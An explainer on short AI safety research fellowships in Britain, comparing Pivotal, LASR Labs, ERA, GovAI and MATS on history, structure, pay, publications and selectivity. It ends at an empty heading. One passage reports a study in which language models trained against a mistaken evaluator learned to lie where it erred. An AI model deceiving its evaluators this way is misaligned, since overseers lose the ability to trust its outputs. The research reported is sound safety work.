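# The Pivotal Research Fellowship, LASR Labs and other short in-person AI safety fellowships

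## What are these programmes, and where did they come from?

A short AI safety fellowship is a full-time programme, usually two to four months long, in which people new to the field carry out and write up a research project with guidance from an experienced researcher. AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Technical work in the field includes testing what AI models can do, working out how they arrive at their outputs, and finding training methods that make them behave as intended. Governance work covers the laws, institutions and company policies that affect AI developers. Programmes in Britain include the Pivotal Research Fellowship and LASR Labs in London, ERA in Cambridge, and the fellowships of the research institute GovAI.

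Most programmes call their participants fellows, though LASR Labs just calls them participants. Fellows receive a stipend but are not employees. Backgrounds vary. LASR Labs has taken undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and people with doctorates in chemistry or physics who had never worked directly on AI safety. But Joe Hardie, whose organisation runs LASR Labs, told the blogger Gergő Gaspar that participants typically understand the subject fairly well before they arrive, and that many have already taken an introductory reading course. They come for a published result that shows employers they can do research.

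Each project has a mentor (called a supervisor at LASR Labs), an established researcher who normally works elsewhere and advises the fellow or team. A research manager is on the programme's staff and, at Pivotal, helps fellows scope their projects, deal with obstacles and plan their careers. An extension is funded time after the core programme for a fellow to continue the same project.

The end product is most often a paper, though policy briefs and blog posts are also common. The papers that programmes advertise have had different amounts of review. A preprint is a paper posted online without review. A workshop paper has passed a light review for a small meeting attached to a conference. A main-conference paper has passed full review at a selective conference, such as NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML in machine learning.

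The usual point of comparison is MATS, the largest programme of this kind. It started in the winter of 2021–22, and its core programme lasts 12 weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London. Its founders believe that a shortage of capable people holds back work on the risks of AI, and that people from many backgrounds could do that work with mentors, money, computing power and colleagues. By January 2026 MATS had trained 446 fellows with more than 100 mentors, and it counted 631 alumni when it advertised its winter 2027 round later that year. A typical cohort now has more than 100 fellows, nearly as many as Pivotal's first seven rounds combined.

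### Pivotal: from a Swiss summer school to London

Pivotal now resembles a smaller MATS, but it is slightly older. In April 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund for projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, paid $34,064 to Naomi Nederlof of EA Geneva. EA Geneva is a local group in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The money was for a six-week summer programme on global catastrophic risks (disasters on the scale of a severe pandemic or a nuclear war) for up to ten students in Switzerland. The programme became the fellowship of the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI).

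Ozzie Gooen, who assessed the application in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report, thought the programme safe in that it was small and EA Geneva had run events without trouble. Gooen also thought it risky, because it was new and still needed advisers, and it was unclear how many promising students in Switzerland would not go to a competing summer programme elsewhere. Gooen had two precedents in mind, a summer programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which was not running that year, and another from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Demand was higher than expected. The fund later paid for four more students, whom other summer programmes had referred, and CHERI seems to have opened applications to the rest of Europe.

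CHERI, then, modelled its fellowship on the university summer school on existential risk, and its first cohort met some months before MATS existed. The fellowship kept this model for three summers. In the third, it offered eight weeks in Geneva and particularly wanted governance projects, because CHERI had links with policy organisations in the field (CHERI, 2023).

In 2024, CHERI became Pivotal Research and held its fourth fellowship in London, over nine weeks from July to the end of August. Pivotal (2024) said it changed its name because its work was no longer confined to Switzerland. Nederlof stepped back to an advisory role. Tobias Häberli, who had directed CHERI's programmes, became co-director with Tilman Räuker, who had been a research manager at ERA.

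A reader of the announcement suggested that London offered more contacts, but that the move would make the fellowship harder to distinguish from ERA and MATS, and that mainland Europe was more neglected. Pivotal largely agreed with these pros and cons. It moved mainly because the Swiss network was small. Its staff had also learned that a fellowship is a poor way to build a new hub, because it is seasonal and the fellows leave when it ends. Access to mentors was a minor factor, since the staff expected most meetings between fellows and mentors to be online anyway. Pivotal therefore knowingly gave up some distinctness for a larger local network, which matters when judging what another London programme adds.

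Pivotal has grown since its first London summer, when it hosted 15 fellows (Pivotal, 2024). Seven worked on AI governance, six on technical AI safety and two on biosecurity, the prevention of dangerous disease outbreaks. In 2025 it offered 38 places across two cohorts, an average of 19 each. By April 2026 it had 129 alumni from seven cohorts and was planning for about 25 fellows in the next.

Those seven cohorts include the three Swiss ones. Subtracting the 53 fellows of 2024 and 2025 leaves 76. If the early 2026 cohort had the usual 25 or so, about 50 of Pivotal's alumni, or two in five, attended the older programme on catastrophic risks in general. Any claim about what "Pivotal alumni" went on to do therefore covers people from two rather different fellowships.

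Pivotal did not begin as a "post-MATS" programme, but the label is fair now. Like MATS, it has outside mentors, research managers and funded extensions. Pivotal used to choose fellows first and then find them mentors, but in 2025 candidates applied to named mentors who had their own research directions (*Applications open*, 2025). It is harder to establish whether Pivotal took any of this directly from MATS, although the head of MATS became an adviser to Pivotal in the year of the move.

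Movement from these programmes to MATS is better documented than the reverse, so the label would mislead if it suggested a programme that people attend after MATS. Pivotal lists MATS, GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy among the fellowships its fellows later joined. The form is still changing. Häberli, who posts as Tobias H, announced a separate Frontier Biodefense Fellowship for August 2026 and a main fellowship of at least 15 weeks from January 2027.

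### LASR Labs: from unpaid summer project to paper factory

LASR Labs started as AI Safety Hub Labs. In summer 2023 the organisation AI Safety Hub put 22 people into five teams, gave each team a supervisor and asked for a preprint after 12 weeks. Some participants worked part-time. There was not enough funding to pay anyone; the grant described in Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Hub Safety Labs* was £37,359.

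The original aim was only to get people started on AI safety research, and AI Safety Hub (2023) said it was pleasantly surprised by the quality of the work. One team trained language models with rewards from an evaluator that made systematic mistakes. The models learned to lie, and the larger ones learned to lie specifically in the cases the evaluator got wrong. Another team defined collusion between learning agents mathematically and proposed three ways to reduce it in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. NeurIPS workshops had accepted three of the five papers by the time of the write-up. A few months later, four of the five had been accepted, including work at ICLR. Felix Hofstätter, a member of the team that studied lying, has since supervised a LASR team while working at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

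For the 2024 round, the organisers renamed the programme London AI Safety Research Labs, made it full-time and moved it into a shared office alongside Pivotal. In the announcement, they recommended it to people who wanted to work in a team and publish in an academic style. They also promised practice in research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth working on. Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* records a grant of £230,010, about six times the size of the earlier one. Participants now receive £15,000 towards living costs.

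The programme's purpose has changed along with its budget. AI Safety Hub set out to help people get started in AI safety. LASR Labs now describes the programme as designed to produce research, with every team working towards a paper, and looks for people who want to join a technical safety team within a year.

LASR Labs is now one of several programmes run by Arcadia Impact, a London organisation with a similar history. Hardie, Arcadia's co-director, told Gaspar that the organisation grew out of work with effective altruism groups at London universities, and later broadened to include professionals and focus more on AI safety. Arcadia also places experienced software engineers on safety projects and trains students for careers in AI governance.

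The Laboratory for AI Security Research, another British body, is also known as LASR. The shared initials are a coincidence, but they regularly make it harder to search for either one. The British government launched the laboratory in 2024 to strengthen national security, as a partnership of government, universities and industry. Its partners include the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and the Alan Turing Institute, and it has a hub in Stratford, east London. Plexal, the company that leads its work with industry, says the laboratory works on AI security, which protects AI systems from attack, rather than AI safety, which tries to limit the harm that AI does to people.

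### ERA and GovAI

ERA began much like CHERI. In 2022 the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) advertised a paid ten-week summer fellowship in Cambridge for aspiring researchers, including undergraduates. The following spring, *Existential Risk Alliance Summer Research Fellowship* (Futerman, 2023) invited applications to what appears to be the same fellowship under a new name, the Existential Risk Alliance, or ERA. Futerman sent the invitation to a geoengineering mailing list because some fellows studied climate change as a threat to human survival. Like Pivotal, ERA has since moved from catastrophic risks in general to concentrate on AI, covering both technical safety and governance.

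GovAI is mainly a research institute, but it also runs fellowships. It began inside the University of Oxford and is now an independent non-profit. Its fellowships last three months, take place in London or Washington, and focus on policy and governance. Fellows on the research track choose their own project, according to *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*. Washington fellows spend their first two weeks surveying the policy landscape before settling on a proposal, and may produce a report, a journal article or a newspaper opinion piece, according to *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*. London also has an applied track for projects outside traditional research. *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* lists the UK government's AI Security Institute among the bodies that have pitched projects for it.

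### One office, overlapping people

The London Initiative for Safe AI, or LISA, is the shared office where Pivotal and LASR Labs take place. It opened in September 2023 and is now a registered charity. According to LISA's *Job ad*, its main project is the co-working space. Organisations such as Apollo Research rent desks there all year, while programmes use it only when they have a cohort. MATS has used it since it opened for fellows on extensions.

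Fox, Brozowski and colleagues made the case for London in *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*. They called it the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices, and pointed to the many engineers and researchers who couldn't move to California because of visas, partners or family. They also said that many strong people finished MATS or a relevant doctorate and then couldn't find a job in AI safety because there were so few, and that researchers working alone got less done. An office could give them colleagues while they looked for work. If they were right, the main shortage was of jobs rather than training, which weakens the case for starting another training programme.

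Several people hold roles at more than one of these organisations. Ryan Kidd co-founded MATS and is its chief executive, co-founded LISA and sits on its board, and has advised Pivotal since 2024. Marius Hobbhahn, a MATS alumnus and mentor, runs Apollo Research, whose staff supervise teams at LASR Labs, and joined LISA's advisory board. Callum McDougall of Google DeepMind has advised LISA and supervised for LASR Labs.

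The programmes recruit mentors from the same few employers. Google DeepMind researchers mentor at MATS, Pivotal and LASR Labs. MATS and LASR Labs both have mentors from the AI Security Institute, and MATS and Pivotal both have mentors from Redwood Research, a Californian safety organisation. The programmes also send each other applicants. In 2025, Pivotal advised candidates to apply to ERA too if they were happy for the staff to choose their mentor.

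They also depend on the same funder. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave Pivotal 354,860 Swiss francs for its first London summer (Open Philanthropy, *Pivotal Research Summer Research Fellowship 2024*) and gave LISA £1,268,000 in March 2025 (Open Philanthropy, *London Initiative for Safe AI*, 2025). Hardie told Gaspar that the funder was good to work with, but saw an obvious danger in relying on it, because the organisations it supports would have few other funders to turn to if its priorities changed.

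None of this is surprising in a field that Kidd estimates has between 2,000 and 4,000 full-time workers, but it means that the people who know these programmes best are seldom outsiders to them. Kidd favours an independent evaluator for AI safety projects, similar to GiveWell for charities, and would pay for one if it weren't for the conflict of interest.

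## How does a fellowship produce a paper in a few months, and how does MATS differ?

A few months is short for a research project, especially a newcomer's first. Fellowships save time at the start because a mentor has usually already found a promising question, and some pay fellows to continue after the programme ends. Pivotal and LASR Labs share an office but organise the research period quite differently.

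### One fellow and a mentor at Pivotal

Candidates apply to named mentors, so a Pivotal fellow arrives with at least the outline of a topic. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* lists Tyler Tracy of Redwood Research among the mentors for the February to April 2026 cohort. He offered work on control evaluations, which test whether developers could stop an AI system from doing damage even if it tries to. Max Reddel offered a policy topic: what middle-sized powers should do about transformative AI.

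The fellow then works full-time at LISA for nine weeks, meeting one-to-one with the mentor and getting support from a research manager each week. With only nine mentor meetings, the fellow makes most day-to-day decisions. The research manager's help with scoping matters because a false start that goes unnoticed for two weeks uses up more than a fifth of the programme.

Most fellows finish a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages, and they keep ownership of it. Pivotal also accepts policy briefs and blog posts, so a fellow can complete the programme without submitting anything to a conference.

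Fellows with strong projects can then get up to six months of further funding, mentorship and desk space, so a project begun in the nine-week fellowship can last about eight months. In April 2026, Pivotal described these extensions as a substantial part of what it offers.

The main Pivotal fellowship that Tobias H announced for 18 January 2027 will last more than 15 weeks, longer than the core programme at either LASR Labs or MATS. This may be because of Pivotal's experience with extensions. If most fellows who ask for more time get it, Pivotal may as well give them some of it at the start and spare them an application halfway through their research. But Pivotal will also be committed to weak projects for longer.

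Pivotal does not always have fellows work alone. In its biodefence fellowship, Pivotal often encouraged group projects, and it limited extensions to two months.

### A team and a compulsory paper at LASR Labs

LASR participants arrive without a project. They spend the first week (week 0) studying and criticising a handful of candidate projects with help from the staff. They then state their preferences, and the staff match them into teams of three or four, each with a supervisor. The teams have the next 12 weeks to write and submit a paper. A preprint is enough, so the paper doesn't have to pass any review.

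Week 0 exists because the choice of question can matter more than how well a team answers it, and researchers often need years to learn to choose well. One week can't replace those years, and participants choose from a list that others have already filtered, which is easier than thinking of a good question. But they compare several projects, which a fellow who arrives with a settled topic may never do.

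A team's main advantage is extra labour. Three or four people working for 12 weeks put in 36 to 48 person-weeks, compared with nine for a Pivotal fellow working alone. They lose some of that time to coordination, but one member can run experiments while another writes, and they can check each other's code. A supervisor also reaches more people per hour, which matters if ERA is right that only a handful of mentors and organisations are working on the problem.

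A participant loses clear credit. An employer can't easily tell from a paper with five names who had the idea and who ran the experiments, whereas a solo project leaves much less doubt. A participant may also end up on a second-choice project.

Requiring a paper forces people to finish, but it favours questions that are likely to yield a publishable result within 12 weeks, such as measuring a flaw in an existing technique. It is less suited to slow theoretical work, or to advice for a government department that wants a short brief. A team whose idea fails in week eight also has a strong incentive to salvage a paper from it, even if dropping the idea might be better. It is hard to say how much this matters, since nobody seems to have tried both formats on comparable groups of people.

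### MATS as a collection of small programmes

Like Pivotal, MATS offers independent projects and at least an hour a week with a mentor, but it runs longer and is divided into streams, each with its own research agenda and working habits. Its Summer 2026 programme had places for 120 fellows and listed 100 mentors.

How a fellow gets a project depends on the stream. In one on agent foundations, which here means working out when people could justifiably trust an AI system, fellows discuss the mentor's current research and settle on a topic by about the second week. In a stream that builds cybersecurity tests, the mentors assign the direction and fellows decide how to pursue it.

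The "megastream", which many mentors share, comes closest to LASR's week 0. Dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations pitch projects at the start. Fellows have about a week to try some out before stating their preferences, and begin their assigned projects in week two. Trying a project can expose practical problems that are hard to spot in a discussion, such as a useless dataset.

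Arthur Conmy, who runs a stream on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), finds it easier to steer a fellow's project than to teach someone from scratch to work fast. A newcomer with little research taste can rely on the mentor's judgment for the 12 weeks, but needs to be able to work fast already.

MATS traditionally asks for a research plan midway through and a talk at a closing symposium, whereas LASR Labs asks for a submitted paper. MATS papers often come later, as Megastream fellows frequently receive funding to complete their projects after the core programme, which usually leads to a paper on which they are first or joint first author. With an extension of 6 to 12 months, a MATS paper may represent 9 to 15 months of work, which matters when comparing it with a LASR paper.

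MATS fellows can also run larger experiments. For winter 2027, MATS offers up to $16,000 a month for computing power on technical projects, which comes to more than $40,000 over the programme. Pivotal offered £2,500 or more per fellow in early 2026. The difference matters little for a policy brief, but a fellow who wants to train models could run experiments at MATS that they couldn't afford at Pivotal without other funding.

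At both programmes, mentors have a large say in what newcomers study. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) sorts advertised projects and mentor streams by research theme, covering MATS, Pivotal and two largely remote programmes, SPAR and AI Safety Camp. Garg treats each project as a senior researcher's bet on what is worth pursuing. That seems right, but the advertised projects are what mentors hoped to supervise, and some never find a fellow and others change once the work begins.

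### The terms side by side

The table gives terms for the cohort named at the top of each column. They should not be carried over to other years.

| | Pivotal | LASR Labs | ERA | GovAI, research track | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cohort** | 29 June–28 August 2026 | 11 January–9 April 2027 | 18 January–26 March 2027 | 18 January–9 April 2027 | 19 January–10 April 2027 |
| **Length** | 9 weeks (more than 15 from January 2027) | 13 weeks | 10 weeks | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
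| **Place** | London | London | Cambridge | London | Mainly Berkeley and London |
| **Stipend** | £6,000–£8,000, plus £2,000 for accommodation | £15,000 | £10,000 | £12,000 | $6,400 a month, plus housing |
| **Unit of work** | One fellow with a mentor | Team of 3–4 with a supervisor | One fellow with a mentor | One fellow with a mentor | Usually one fellow with one or more mentors |
| **Fields** | Technical safety, governance, AI and biology | Technical safety | Technical safety, governance | Governance and policy | Technical safety, governance, security, biosecurity, founding organisations |
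| **Expected output** | Paper or policy brief | Submitted paper | Research project | Research project of the fellow's choice | Research plan and talk, often a paper later |
| **Extension** | Up to 6 months | None advertised | 6 months or more for top fellows | None advertised | 6–12 months |

The figure for GovAI's stipend comes from a post on the listings site After School Africa, *GovAI UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track (£12,000 Salary)*, so applicants should check it with GovAI.

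Among the British fellowships, LASR Labs pays about £1,150 a week, and ERA and GovAI pay about £1,000. Pivotal pays between £670 and £890, but its accommodation money raises that to between £890 and £1,110, which is close to the others. The MATS stipend is harder to compare because MATS covers housing separately and rents in Berkeley and London are high.

These figures go out of date quickly. LASR Labs raised its stipend from £11,000 to £15,000 during 2026. Pivotal paid £5,000 in the summer of 2025, according to its announcement for that cohort. MATS offered $15,000 for its full summer 2026 programme, then $5,000 a month that autumn. In November 2026, cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) still listed the summer rate of $1,250 a week for MATS's winter 2027 round.

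### How many fellows get an extension?

Pivotal has published two figures for extensions, about 70% and about 90%. The two may not measure the same thing, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that extensions became easier to get.

In its advertisement for the early 2026 cohort, Pivotal said that about 70% of recent fellows had continued on funded extensions. Harvard FAS career services' listing for the same cohort, *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow Senior Research Fellow*, gives the same figure as the share of fellows who applied for an extension. The 90% figure is from April 2026, when Pivotal gave it as the acceptance rate for its latest cohort.

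If 16 fellows in a cohort of 20 apply to stay on, and 70% of the whole cohort continue, then 14 of the 16 applicants are accepted, or 88%. Pivotal could then have reported 70% one season and about 90% the next with almost no change in its acceptance rate. If the Harvard version is correct and 70% is the share of applicants accepted, only 11 of the 16 would have received an extension, just over half the cohort, and the later figure is a real increase. To settle this, Pivotal would need to publish how many fellows in each cohort finished, applied and were accepted.

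MATS has reported that about 75% of fellows continue into the extension, and that about 80% of those who apply for it in recent cohorts are accepted. The two figures are consistent if nearly all fellows apply.

Acceptance rates this high also make an extension weak evidence of a project's quality. Some selection happens earlier, when fellows with a job offer or a stalled project decide not to apply.

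### What gets published

LASR Labs has the clearest publication record, because each team produces one paper and outsiders can count the teams. Four of the five 2023 teams had papers accepted, mostly at workshops. NeurIPS workshops accepted all five papers in 2024, and NeurIPS accepted half of the spring 2025 cohort's papers.

This probably isn't a decline. Each workshop sets its own standards, the papers are often short, and reviewers tend to ask whether the work would interest attendees. Most workshops also let authors submit the same work to a full conference later. The NeurIPS main conference accepted only about a quarter of submissions in 2025, so if LASR's spring 2025 figure refers to the main conference, half is a better result than five out of five at workshops.

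NeurIPS takes submissions for its main conference in May and for most of its workshops in late summer. A spring cohort can therefore aim for the main conference, while a team that finishes in September is just in time for a workshop.

Even a main-conference acceptance involves a good deal of luck. In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers sent a sample of submissions to two separate committees, and each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A LASR cohort produces about five papers, so one lucky or unlucky decision changes its success rate by about 20 percentage points.

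LASR Labs also advertises three main-conference papers at NeurIPS 2025, including one chosen for an oral presentation, and a best paper award at an ICML workshop that year. These are real achievements, but a reader can't calculate a success rate from them without knowing how many papers the teams submitted.

MATS reports more than 215 publications and 17,000 citations from 631 alumni, or roughly one publication for every three people, but it doesn't break the total down by cohort or level of review. The five LASR teams of 2023 had 22 members, or one paper for every four or five people. The two ratios aren't comparable because the MATS total has built up over years and may include work from extensions, while its newest alumni have hardly had time to publish. The MATS citations average about 80 per publication, but a few highly cited papers can raise an average like that a lot.

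Pivotal's cohort announcements don't include a count of accepted papers. Pivotal says most fellows complete a paper or report, but completing a paper is easier than getting one accepted. A count of conference papers would also understate the work of both Pivotal and GovAI, because it would leave out good policy briefs.

### From a London summer to NeurIPS

*A is for Absorption* (2024), a paper from that year's LASR cohort, shows what a team can do in 12 weeks and how long the remaining work takes. Chanin, Wilken-Smith, Dulka and colleagues, supervised by Joseph Bloom, examined sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for looking inside language models.

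A language model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, which people can't read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rebuild each list from a few entries in a large dictionary. They hope each entry, called a latent, will stand for one recognisable concept. Training penalises using many latents at once, which makes the autoencoder "sparse".

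The team asked whether a latent that seems to stand for a concept is active whenever the concept is present. They tested this with the first letters of words, because anyone can check whether a word starts with S. They found latents that appeared to mean "starts with S" but stayed inactive on some words that do, such as "short". A different latent, specific to "short", became active on that word and also carried the information about its first letter. The team called this "feature absorption".

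The penalty explains why this happens. Suppose the model represents "short" as the sum of two directions at right angles, each of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. A common form of the penalty adds up the strengths of all active latents, so using a separate latent for each direction gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent that points along the combined direction can rebuild the same sum with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours the combined latent for "short", and the general "starts with S" latent ends up inactive on that word.

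The team found absorption across hundreds of autoencoders, and changing the autoencoders' size or sparsity did not solve the problem. This matters for safety because some researchers hope to use latents to detect behavior such as deception. A latent that seemed to detect deception could miss particular kinds of it for the same reason that the S latent misses "short", and researchers could not tell this from how well it detected the other kinds.

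The question suited the format because the correct answers were easy to obtain, other researchers had already released autoencoders to test, and several people could work on different parts at once. The team posted a preprint in September 2024, at the end of the programme, and the workshop accepted the paper that autumn. NeurIPS later accepted it for an oral presentation at its main conference in December 2025.

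The paper therefore appears twice in LASR's record, once among the five workshop papers of 2024 and once among the three main-conference papers of 2025, so at most two of those three came from the spring 2025 cohort.

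## Who gets in, and when is it worth applying?

Pivotal, LASR Labs and MATS select applicants differently, largely because they choose projects at different times. MATS also screens applicants centrally before any mentor reviews them.

### From the first form to an offer

Pivotal switched to named mentors in 2025 so that people who knew the field would scope the projects before fellows arrived. Applicants could still ask the staff to find them a mentor, but this was no longer the main route. The drawback is that a good candidate whose interests match none of the listed mentors has little to apply for. In Pivotal's experience, a strong match with a particular mentor can matter more than an applicant's overall background.

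Pivotal's main form for the summer 2026 cohort took most people less than an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor they applied to. Shortlisted candidates then recorded a video interview, which takes under ten minutes according to Opportunities for Youth (2026), a listings site. The next stages were a work task specific to the mentor and a personal interview. Pivotal offered $1,000 to anyone who recommended a successful applicant, ten times what it had offered a year earlier. It already had plenty of applicants, so the larger reward presumably means it was still short of very good ones.

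LASR Labs selects applicants through a skills assessment and an interview. It has no fixed experience requirements, and it refers applicants to researcher Ethan Perez's advice on empirical alignment research for a description of the skills it values. Staff form the teams only at the end of week 0, so the assessment has to identify people who could contribute to any of several projects.

The MATS application has three stages. In the first stage of the winter 2027 round, applicants had to describe their background, write two answers of roughly 200 to 600 words, give contact details for two references and take a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Applicants chose one or more of seven tracks, such as policy or biosecurity.

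The second stage depended on the track. Applicants on the empirical track took one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill, including a three-to-five-hour coding assessment. If they passed, they applied to particular streams. Applicants on the other tracks applied directly to streams. In the third stage, mentors read the applications, often held interviews or set work tests, and ranked the people they wanted. Applicants also ranked the streams, and MATS used both sets of rankings to make each successful applicant a single offer.

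According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, applicants can apply to as many streams as they like, but they may not use a language model to write their answers unless a particular test allows it.

The central tests are fairly new. A year earlier, applicants applied separately to each stream, and MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29* warned that the process was not standardised between streams. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, the blogger yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful application in that round: four on the general form, 13 on the stream applications, two on a coding test and three on a work test. Under the newer system, someone who fails the empirical assessments does not have to write the stream applications, which took up more than half of yeedrag's time.

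### What the acceptance rates mean

Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* estimated a 3.5% acceptance rate for applications due in November 2025. By April 2026, Pivotal put its usual rate at around 3%.

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. Among people who completed every application stage in 2025, the rate was about 7%. MATS now tells applicants that it selects about 4–7%, a range that may reflect these two ways of counting. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* gives about 5% for summer 2026.

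Pivotal therefore has a lower acceptance rate than MATS, but it probably isn't harder to get into. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts programmes by how ready an applicant should be, and places MATS a stage above Pivotal, LASR Labs and ERA. Its author calls the grid "somewhat vibes based", so it is at most evidence of reputation, and the acceptance rates aren't much better as evidence of difficulty.

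Acceptance rates depend on who counts as an applicant. Of every 1,000 people who started an application to MATS in summer 2025, around 610 completed every stage and about 43 got a place. A programme that counts unfinished applications will look more selective than one that leaves them out.

The length of the application form also affects the acceptance rate. At a 3% rate, a cohort of 25 has about 830 applicants. If a shorter form attracts 200 more people with no real chance, the rate falls to 2.4%, even though the same 25 people get in. A longer form raises the rate by putting off people who think they will fail.

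Programmes also attract different applicants. The *Roadmap* puts the chance of getting into SPAR at about 20% for someone who applies to three to five projects. SPAR is part-time, unpaid and online, so it can take more people, and its applicants don't have to leave a job or move to London. According to cleverhack's summary, the *Roadmap* gives 3–10% for selective full-time programmes and about 1.6% for the Anthropic Fellows Program, which had more than 2,000 applications. LASR Labs' latest announcement doesn't give an acceptance rate.

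### The people who get in

No single background dominates. Pivotal has taken an 18-year-old computer science undergraduate, a physicist with a doctorate and a software engineer with 20 years' experience. MATS has taken undergraduates, senior engineers and senior policymakers, and GovAI welcomes both early-career applicants and people with established records in neighbouring fields. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is by someone who joined the OpenAI safety team's stream with no machine-learning experience and little work experience, after doing badly on several parts of the application.

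These cases show that an unusual CV doesn't rule anyone out, but they don't show how likely such applicants are to get in. Programmes tend to mention fellows with unusual backgrounds, and people who get in have more reason to write encouraging posts. To estimate an undergraduate's chances, one would need to know how many undergraduates applied.

Fellowships that require no experience may still expect preparation. MATS doesn't ask for previous work in AI safety, but it expects applicants to already know the main arguments about AI risk. Its strongest candidates have good references and a record of research or of skill relevant to their stream. It suggests first gaining research experience at places such as SPAR. It also encourages people to reapply, and routinely accepts some who have applied many times.

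### Pivotal's model of whether to apply

Pivotal published its calculator because it worried that promising people would see a 3.5% acceptance rate and give up. The calculator treats an application as a bet:

**Expected value = P × (F + I − A) + V − C**

P is the applicant's chance of acceptance. F is the financial value of the fellowship: the stipend plus about £1,500 for travel, accommodation and meals. I is its intangible value, including contacts, mentorship, career benefits and any good the research does. A is the value of whatever the applicant would otherwise do during those weeks. V is the value of what they learn by applying, which Pivotal sets at £10. C is the cost of applying, which is the hours spent multiplied by what the applicant thinks an hour is worth.

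Pivotal gives two fictional examples, an undergraduate and an early-career professional. The last row of the table, calculated from the numbers in those examples, shows the chance of acceptance at which applying breaks even.

| | Undergraduate | Professional, ordinary place | Professional, senior place |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of acceptance (P)** | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| **Financial value (F)** | £7,500 | £7,500 | £9,500 |
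| **Intangible value (I)** | £8,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| **Alternative (A)** | £3,000 | £16,000 | £16,000 |
| **Gain if accepted (F + I − A)** | £12,500 | £1,500 | £3,500 |
| **Cost of applying (C)** | £80 (4 hours at £20) | £180 (3 hours at £60) | £180 (3 hours at £60) |
| **Expected value** | +£180 | −£20 | +£180 |
| **Break-even chance** | 0.6% | 11.3% | 4.9% |

For the undergraduate, the expected gain from applying is 0.02 × £12,500 + £10 − £80 = £180. The professional is five times as likely to get in but can expect to lose £20 by applying for an ordinary place, because the job they would give up is worth almost as much as the fellowship.

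The professional's result depends heavily on guesswork. Adding just over £200 to the £10,000 of intangible value makes applying worthwhile, and nobody can value contacts and mentorship that precisely. If the professional used the undergraduate's figure of £8,000, they would lose £500 by getting in, and a better chance of acceptance would make applying even less worthwhile. Cutting the application from three hours to two changes the result from −£20 to +£40. Pivotal therefore suggests a short, targeted application for people who are undecided.

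The undergraduate's result is more robust, because applying comes out £20 ahead even if the intangible value is zero. So the model is most useful to people whose time has a low hourly value and whose alternative pays poorly. They can mostly ignore the intangible value, which is the hardest number to estimate. For someone with a good job, the model mainly shows that they need to decide how much they want to change career.

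People who think AI safety is the world's most pressing problem will nearly always get a positive result. Pivotal suggests that they might value their contribution at tens of thousands of "moral pounds". Adding £30,000 of intangible value raises the professional's result for an ordinary place from −£20 to +£1,980. The post ends by advising readers to trust their gut and apply if a negative result feels wrong, and to trust the numbers and apply if the result is positive but they feel unsure.

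It gives one example of a person who probably shouldn't apply. They have a 1% chance of getting in, value their time at £100 an hour, have a very good job and aren't sure they want a career in AI safety. If the form takes them three hours, getting in would have to be worth at least £29,000 more than staying in their job to justify applying.

### Objections from a reluctant applicant

A commenter who identified with the discouraged applicants described in the post argued that the case against applying was stronger than Pivotal had presented it. Pivotal fully accepted one correction, that anyone who counts the fellowship's intangible benefits should also count those of the alternative, such as contacts made in another job.

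The reader's most damaging point was that chances are probably very uneven. If a programme takes only exceptional people and more of them apply than it has places for, a minority of applicants have a good chance and the rest have almost none. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 35 places, and 100 of them have a 30% chance each. They take 30 places on average, which leaves five for the other 900, a chance of about 0.6% each. At that chance the undergraduate's £180 disappears. Pivotal had already said that applicants aren't random draws from the pool and advised them to compare themselves with past fellows. That comparison helps a little, but the published profiles include only people who got in.

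The reader also pointed out that many people apply for everything they can, so an hour spent on Pivotal's form is an hour taken from another application. Pivotal replied that the value people put on their time already accounts for most of this, and that what they would do during the fellowship matters far more, since a fellowship takes over 100 times as many hours as an application. The comparison of hours is correct, but an applicant is certain to spend the time on the form and has perhaps a 3% chance of spending nine weeks on the fellowship.

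yeedrag recommended putting effort into the MATS general form because other fellowships ask similar questions, so many of the answers can be reused. For someone applying to several programmes, each extra form therefore takes less work than the model implies.

Another complaint was that most rejected applicants seem to get no useful feedback, so the reader thought they would learn more from applying where they had a better chance of an interview. Pivotal considered £10 a cautious allowance and expected any difference to be too small to matter.

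The reader added that applying for positions with better odds might bring several offers at once, making them easier to compare. Overlapping schedules now help with this. For the cohorts starting in January 2027, MATS, ERA and LASR Labs all closed applications between 6 and 20 September, and both MATS and LASR Labs planned to send offers in November.

Finally, repeated rejection is demoralising. Pivotal replied that people who hate applying can value their time more highly, perhaps at £200 an hour. This fits the formula, but it supports the reader's point, because a four-hour application then costs the undergraduate £800 and the expected value falls from +£180 to −£540. The reader remained unsure, and thought they might apply anyway.

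### The cost to all applicants together

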